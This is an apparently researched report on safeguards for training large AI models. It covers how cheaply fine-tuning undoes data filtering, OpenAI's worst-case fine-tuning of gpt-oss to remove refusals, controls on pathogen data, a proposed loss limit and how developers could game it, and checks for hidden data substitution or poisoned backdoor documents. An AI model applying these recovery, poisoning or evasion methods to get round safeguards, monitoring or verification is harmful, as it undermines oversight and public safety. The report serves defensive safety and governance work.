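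Further training for 28.9 chip-hours (about $116) raised Evo 2's average correlation on mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without such a filter. Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 without retraining Evo 2, by fitting a simple statistical model to its internal activity using a few thousand measured mutations. Testing only a model's outputs can therefore miss abilities it already has.

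Correlations this low have limited practical use, and Wei and colleagues say that malicious users couldn't readily exploit Evo 2's current abilities. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the missing ability came back. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* tested the same exclusion by training Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. The training improved the model's predictions of human viruses that were not in the new data.

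### Why the most durable safeguard is still cheap to undo

Researchers call filtering durable because it withstands more training than post-training safeguards, which fail after very little. But an attacker's cost depends on the absolute amount of training needed. A filtered model has already learned language, general biology and how to learn from new text, so the attacker only has to train it on the missing subject. In the O'Brien experiment, the attack used 0.055% as many tokens as the original training.

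Large relative improvements can therefore be very small in dollars. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text their 1-billion-parameter models needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Safeguard | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then post-training removal | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

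Suppression raised the compute needed for recovery 20-fold, but the 2.09 million tokens needed would take one H100 about 40 seconds and cost about four cents. The increase was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size, so suppression may help more in a large model.

These numbers are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens, probably because the tests differ. A model can quickly get better at predicting the vocabulary and style of medical papers without learning many facts. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past the recovery point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with only document filtering. A red team should define recovery by tasks that matter to an attacker, and treat loss as an early signal.

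It is unclear how the compute needed for recovery would change for the 200-billion-parameter example. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The table extrapolates from their result and from the O'Brien attack in three ways.

| What stays the same as models grow | Further training needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The number of tokens in the O'Brien attack | 305 million tokens | $1,200 |
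| That attack's share of the original training tokens, 0.055% | 11 billion tokens | $44,000 |
| The share for the largest protein model, 0.25% to 0.42% | 50 to 83 billion tokens | $200,000 to $330,000 |

The evidence from language models favours the first row, which gives the lowest cost. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters and 100,000 at 1 billion, although the larger model had trained on about nine times as much text. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models, where the share of tokens needed grew with model size. A cautious developer would plan for $1,200. A government or a well-funded criminal group could afford even the highest estimate.

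Data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of training almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more, but may struggle to get good data. Their attack used an existing collection of 24,453 documents. The WMDP benchmark's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they deliberately avoid the most dangerous material, which would take rarer expertise to assemble. If the example model really needed 11 billion tokens, the attacker would have to find more than 70 times as much text as the O'Brien collection contains, or repeat a smaller collection many times.

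Skill is a barrier too, since some people who might misuse a model can't fine-tune one. But a single capable person can restore the removed ability and publish the new weights, and other users then need neither the data nor the skill.

How hard it is to get the data also depends on the subject. Most of the relevant viral protein sequences are public, so for those models the $79 is close to the whole cost. Maiwald and colleagues even recovered some of the lost ability without viral data. Training their largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins.

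### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer can also fix a large compute budget and test how dangerous a model could become within it, whatever the cause. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that testing an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it.

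For the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of compute, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. At $4 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys more than 10,000 times the compute that restored what was removed from the largest protein model.

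OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing the model's abilities. It then used reinforcement learning to make one version as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another as good as possible at hacking exercises. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside biology tests, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached High capability in either biology or cybersecurity, and the company released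 gpt-oss.

This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, because it tests the model an attacker could make and not just the released one. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could do, and found that on most biology tests another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI had not retrained the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. Judging a model against other open models has the same weakness as Moonshot's standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the result depends on what competitors have released.

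The test provided little evidence about data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data was not halved. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the halving had no substantial effect. The two models may differ in other ways, but the result is a reason to doubt that only reducing a subject's share of the training data makes a model safer.

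Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version that kept the security data could be the starting point for a recovery test. A tester could train the released model on security tasks and record how much compute it takes to close the 9.5-point gap in hacking success. The developer of a new model should budget for such a test before pretraining, because the test needs an unfiltered model for comparison and time to retrain the filtered one. The developer should also decide in advance what amount of recovery compute would be too low for an open release.

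### Controlling access to hazardous biological data

If attackers can afford the compute to restore what was filtered out of one model, keeping the data from them may protect more than the filtering does. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls for data that would teach a model more dangerous abilities.

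| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Users must prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
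| 4 | Virus variants with enhanced dangerous traits | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before releasing them. Any model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay there, since its weights could contain the same knowledge. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The government would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

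Maiwald and colleagues' models generally needed data from a virus family to predict its sequences well, which offers some support for withholding that data to limit what a model learns. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the withheld data would have to include close relatives too.

However, the proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have stopped any of the low-compute recoveries above, which used public sequences. It also assumes that the most dangerous abilities depend on measurements of what a virus does, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can do the same for more dangerous traits, restricting the measurements will offer less protection. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI would also be expensive, and countries that didn't adopt the rules could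 publish the data anyway.

A red team should check, for each subject it plans to filter, how much of the removed material is public. If most of it is, the team should assume an attacker already has the data and judge the safeguard only by how much compute the attacker would need to restore what was removed.

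## Deciding whether training may start

A flaw should delay training if the developer can't repair it afterwards. Poisoned documents and hazardous text that slipped past a filter affect the model's parameters, and removing their effects may require retraining. If a model refuses too few harmful requests, more post-training can correct it, so the developer can make fixing that problem a condition for release instead. The developer should secure the weights earlier than that, before the run produces a checkpoint worth stealing.

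Most of the checks take few resources compared with a second run. Training a 4-billion-parameter trial model on the whole example corpus would take about 330,000 chip-hours, or 2% of the full run. If the trial has more than a one-in-fifty chance of preventing a repeat of the full run, it saves more compute than it uses on average, even without counting any harm to the public it might prevent.

Before the red team reports any results, the developer should decide which results would stop the training run. Otherwise, the people who want to train the model will set the threshold already knowing the results.

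### Duties before training and before release

Most rules for AI developers concentrate on release. Those that cover training are mostly voluntary, or they leave the decision with the company.

| Rule or commitment | Before or during training | Before release | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training" | Assess risks | Voluntary |
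| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (2025) | Notify the Commission, test at set points, and "only proceed with the development" if risks are acceptable | Full risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office | The Act is binding, but signing the code is voluntary |
| NIST's draft on misuse risk (2025) | "Anticipate potential misuse risk", partly by comparison with existing models | Test the model and its safeguards | Voluntary |
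| California's SB 53 (2025) | The largest developers publish a safety framework | Transparency report | Binding |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm | Vetoed |

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. That is a strong promise, but the companies set the thresholds themselves. They also agreed to assess risks before training only "as appropriate", so they can decide whether to do it at all.

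The EU's Code of Practice is more detailed. Signatories define trigger points, for example in training compute, at which they run lighter tests during development. However, the deadlines suit long projects better than short runs. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after it knows that the model will meet the threshold, and a first-time signatory then has four more weeks to confirm its safety framework. In the example, that allows 42 days from approval, and the run takes 35, so training could finish before the framework is confirmed.

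SB 1047 would have gone furthest. Its duties would have applied "before beginning to initially train" a model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", write a safety protocol and make senior staff responsible for following it. The bill didn't require a state official to approve the run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by size and cost when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The example run would have fallen below both thresholds, with 24% of the compute threshold and a cost of roughly $33 million to $50 million.

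Company policies also apply most of their requirements at release. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability. It also requires them during development, but only for models at the next level, Critical. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but a rewrite in February 2026 dropped that unilateral commitment.

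In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he did not say how it would decide when this was needed. He also called for regulators to turn company frameworks into mandatory safety bars for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Later that month, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). None of the binding rules in the table requires a company to get outside approval before it starts training.

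### Pachocki's proposal for a limit on loss

In November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They wouldn't cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. Pachocki also wants shared norms for red-teaming a model's safety case, the argument that it is safe enough to use, by the time anyone first uses the model.

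Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit doesn't get looser as training methods improve, because better data and better algorithms lower loss just as more compute does. Mowshowitz quotes a comment in which Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months.

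Developers also have a safety reason to watch loss in particular. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models smarter even when they write no reasoning. Falling loss may therefore be a warning that monitoring misses more of a model's thinking. But loss doesn't directly measure how well a model thinks without writing out its reasoning, so a developer would still have to test for that.

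A loss limit is convenient for deciding whether to start training, because a developer can forecast loss beforehand and measure it during the run. But the example's predicted loss of 1.90 can't be compared with a limit of 0.70, because the prediction is based on different text and a different tokenizer. To make them comparable, the developer would need to fit a new scaling law on a shared test set. Even then, a forecast error of only 0.02 would be as large as the whole range that worries Pachocki.

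Differences between tokenizers are easier to correct for. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes the loss per token look lower. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. Their total losses are 800 and 845, so the second model predicts the passage worse despite its lower loss per token. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the passage makes the comparison fair. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment wasn't hard and that they weren't making a specific proposal yet.

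### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to the article on December 4. He calls it "a valuable contribution" and describes loss as "an excellent research tool" because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's losses. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss with its own code.

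Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A rule that applied only at release would not yet cover any of the three, which is a good argument for limits on training, whichever measure those limits use.

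Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, partly because loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which ranks as more capable on Anthropic's index.

Developers could also game the measure with almost no effort or expense, by changing training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model less able. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that never writes the letter Z gives tokens containing it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on text that includes them, but it could still be extremely capable.

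Anyone would notice that trick, but a smaller one could be enough. If a model gave one token in 200 a probability about 22,000 times too low, each of those tokens would add 10 to the total, and the average would rise by 0.05. That rise is more than twice the width of Pachocki's range and would hide nearly four months of progress at the 2026 pace. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little more to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They also warn that what counts as gaming can be unclear. A developer might have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or to train on something other than predicting the next token.

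Kaplan also objects that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

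These are objections to using loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. He acknowledged that loss doesn't capture advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan would also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions are sensible, but two of the three require a trained model. Before a run starts, the developer still has to rely on forecasts, and loss is the quantity it can forecast best.

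### How much a loss limit would slow progress

The 52% estimate comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and concerns how fast models would keep improving if their loss stopped falling. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, adjusted for tokenizers, and fitted

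capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

where capability is the score on Epoch AI's index. The constant c is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. It came out at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at a fixed loss improved about 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

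If that holds for closed models too, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The fit explains 90% of the variation, and measuring loss on code or on web text made little difference. But none of these developers was working under a limit. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more people and compute into post-training, so models at a fixed loss might then improve faster than they did in the data. The estimate suggests that a loss limit would not stop progress, but it is a poor forecast of how much a limit would slow it.

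Halving the pace could still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple version of the proposal, though they prefer others. They worry most about what they call overhang, where researchers keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If someone stole those methods, or the limit ended, models could improve very quickly. They also think current pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues for limiting research compute instead, which would also slow the discovery of new methods.

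The decision record should include the forecast loss and a ceiling for the measured loss. If the measured loss fell below the forecast, the run would be producing a stronger pretrained model than the developer had approved, which would be a reason for the red team to test early.

### Checking that the declared run is the real one

A limit is useful only if an outsider can check that the developer used the chips as it declared and trained the model on the corpus that was approved.

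Compute logs are the simplest evidence. Chip-hours on a cloud company's bills can reveal a run much larger than the declared one, but they can't show what the chips were computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. It also includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. These give the public a baseline, but readers have to trust Anthropic's accounting until someone independent has checked it.

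Dataset hashes record which files the developer approved. They don't prove that the training software read those files, or that it read nothing else, so someone could hash a clean corpus and train on a different one.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data protocols, which are meant to let a verifier check what data a developer used to train a model. The developer gives the verifier the training data in the order it was used, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks some intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. The developer also commits beforehand to the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, so that the developer can't search for a seed that hides substituted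 data.

Models tend to fit recently seen text unusually well for a while, and the researchers also used this as a check. If a model shows no such improvement on the documents declared for one interval at the next checkpoint, it probably didn't train on them. In experiments on small language models, the checks caught all the attacks known from earlier research on proving how a model was trained.

Repeating the training takes a lot of compute, so a verifier can check only a sample. Suppose the example run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats ten of them, using about 170,000 chip-hours. If the developer had used undeclared data in 100 intervals, the verifier would have about a 65% chance of repeating at least one of them. If an insider had slipped all 250 poisoned documents into a single interval, the chance of repeating that interval would be 1%. Repeated runs on large clusters also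 rarely match exactly, because the chips don't always add numbers in the same order. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which a cheat could exploit. For these reasons, the method is much better at catching a large undeclared dataset than a small amount of poison.

The verifier would also need the data, the code and the weights, which are among a company's most closely guarded secrets. A company can address this by having outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, work inside it. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk teams have.

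METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic is a good indication of what such access can produce. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

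That assessment didn't cover a training corpus or a declared compute total, so it doesn't show that embedded assessors would catch a false declaration. But they are well placed to try, because an assessor with a company login could compare the scheduler's records with the approved plan, recalculate the hashes on the machines that feed data to the chips, and run the proof-of-training-data checks without taking any secrets out of the building.

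### An illustrative decision record

The record below is an illustration with an invented developer and invented findings. Its numbers follow from the example run. The developer plans to keep the weights closed. Its previous model is a year older and used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Plan | 200 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, or 7.0 × 10²⁵ with reinforcement learning and synthetic data |
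| Forecast | 0.53 index units above the last model, with a time horizon about seven times longer. Hacking ability is forecast separately, with low confidence |
| Data findings | The screen caught 285 of 300 planted markers. One vendor's files, 1% of the corpus, have no record of origin |
| Unresolved risks | About 12 of 250 poisoned documents could pass the screen. The danger at this model size is unknown |
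| Decision | Start, subject to the conditions |
| Conditions | Drop the vendor's files and seal the remaining corpus. Screen and hash every later change. Protect the weights from the first day. Explain all reserved chip time. Reconsider the whole record before any open release |
| Test points | 11% of the run (day 4), 44% (day 15), the end of pretraining, and after post-training |
| Authority to stop | The security lead or the evaluation lead, each acting alone |

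Dropping the vendor's files is an easy decision. They make up 1% of the tokens, so removing them would barely change the model's loss, and nobody could trace their source if the model misbehaved after training on them.

The poison result is harder to judge. Twelve documents are far fewer than the 250 that reliably planted a simple backdoor in published experiments, but an attacker who expected the screen could have placed 5,000, and 250 of those would get through. The red team can't rule that out, even with more screening. The developer accepts the risk because it can search the checkpoints for backdoors, keep the model away from sensitive systems and discard it if necessary. If it planned to publish the weights, it couldn't discard the model after release, and the same finding would justify delaying training.

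The test points assume that training methods improved ninefold in a year, which is more cautious than the central estimate of sixfold. On day 4 there is time only for automated tests while the run continues.

A full assessment takes longer, so the plan includes a pause of up to 14 days at the 44% point. Leaving 20,000 chips idle for that long would cost about $13 million to $20 million at rental prices, or 40% of the cost of the run, so the developer should find other work for them. The schedule has room for the pause because the chips are reserved for 90 days, while pretraining takes 35 days, reinforcement learning about nine, and the pause 14. The developer has to explain the remaining 32 or so days before training starts.

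A record like this should also list the results that would have led to a refusal. Here, the developer would not start training if the corpus failed its hash check, if the screen caught fewer than 90% of the markers, or if the forecast put the model above a capability threshold for which no safeguards were ready. During the run, a hash mismatch or a test result above a preset limit stops training automatically. A loss that falls below the forecast by more than the forecast's error margin triggers an extra test.

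Companies will probably find the authority to stop the hardest entry to honour. Either lead can halt the run without asking the person in charge of training, who has a deadline and a very large budget to defend. Restarting requires approval from both leads and the chief executive, with written reasons that an embedded assessor can read. The assessor can't stop the run but can publish that the company overruled an objection.

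Approval covers only the recorded plan. If the developer changed its data mixture partway through, as the K2 Team did, the new data would have to go through the screen, and the security lead could keep the run stopped until the results were available.
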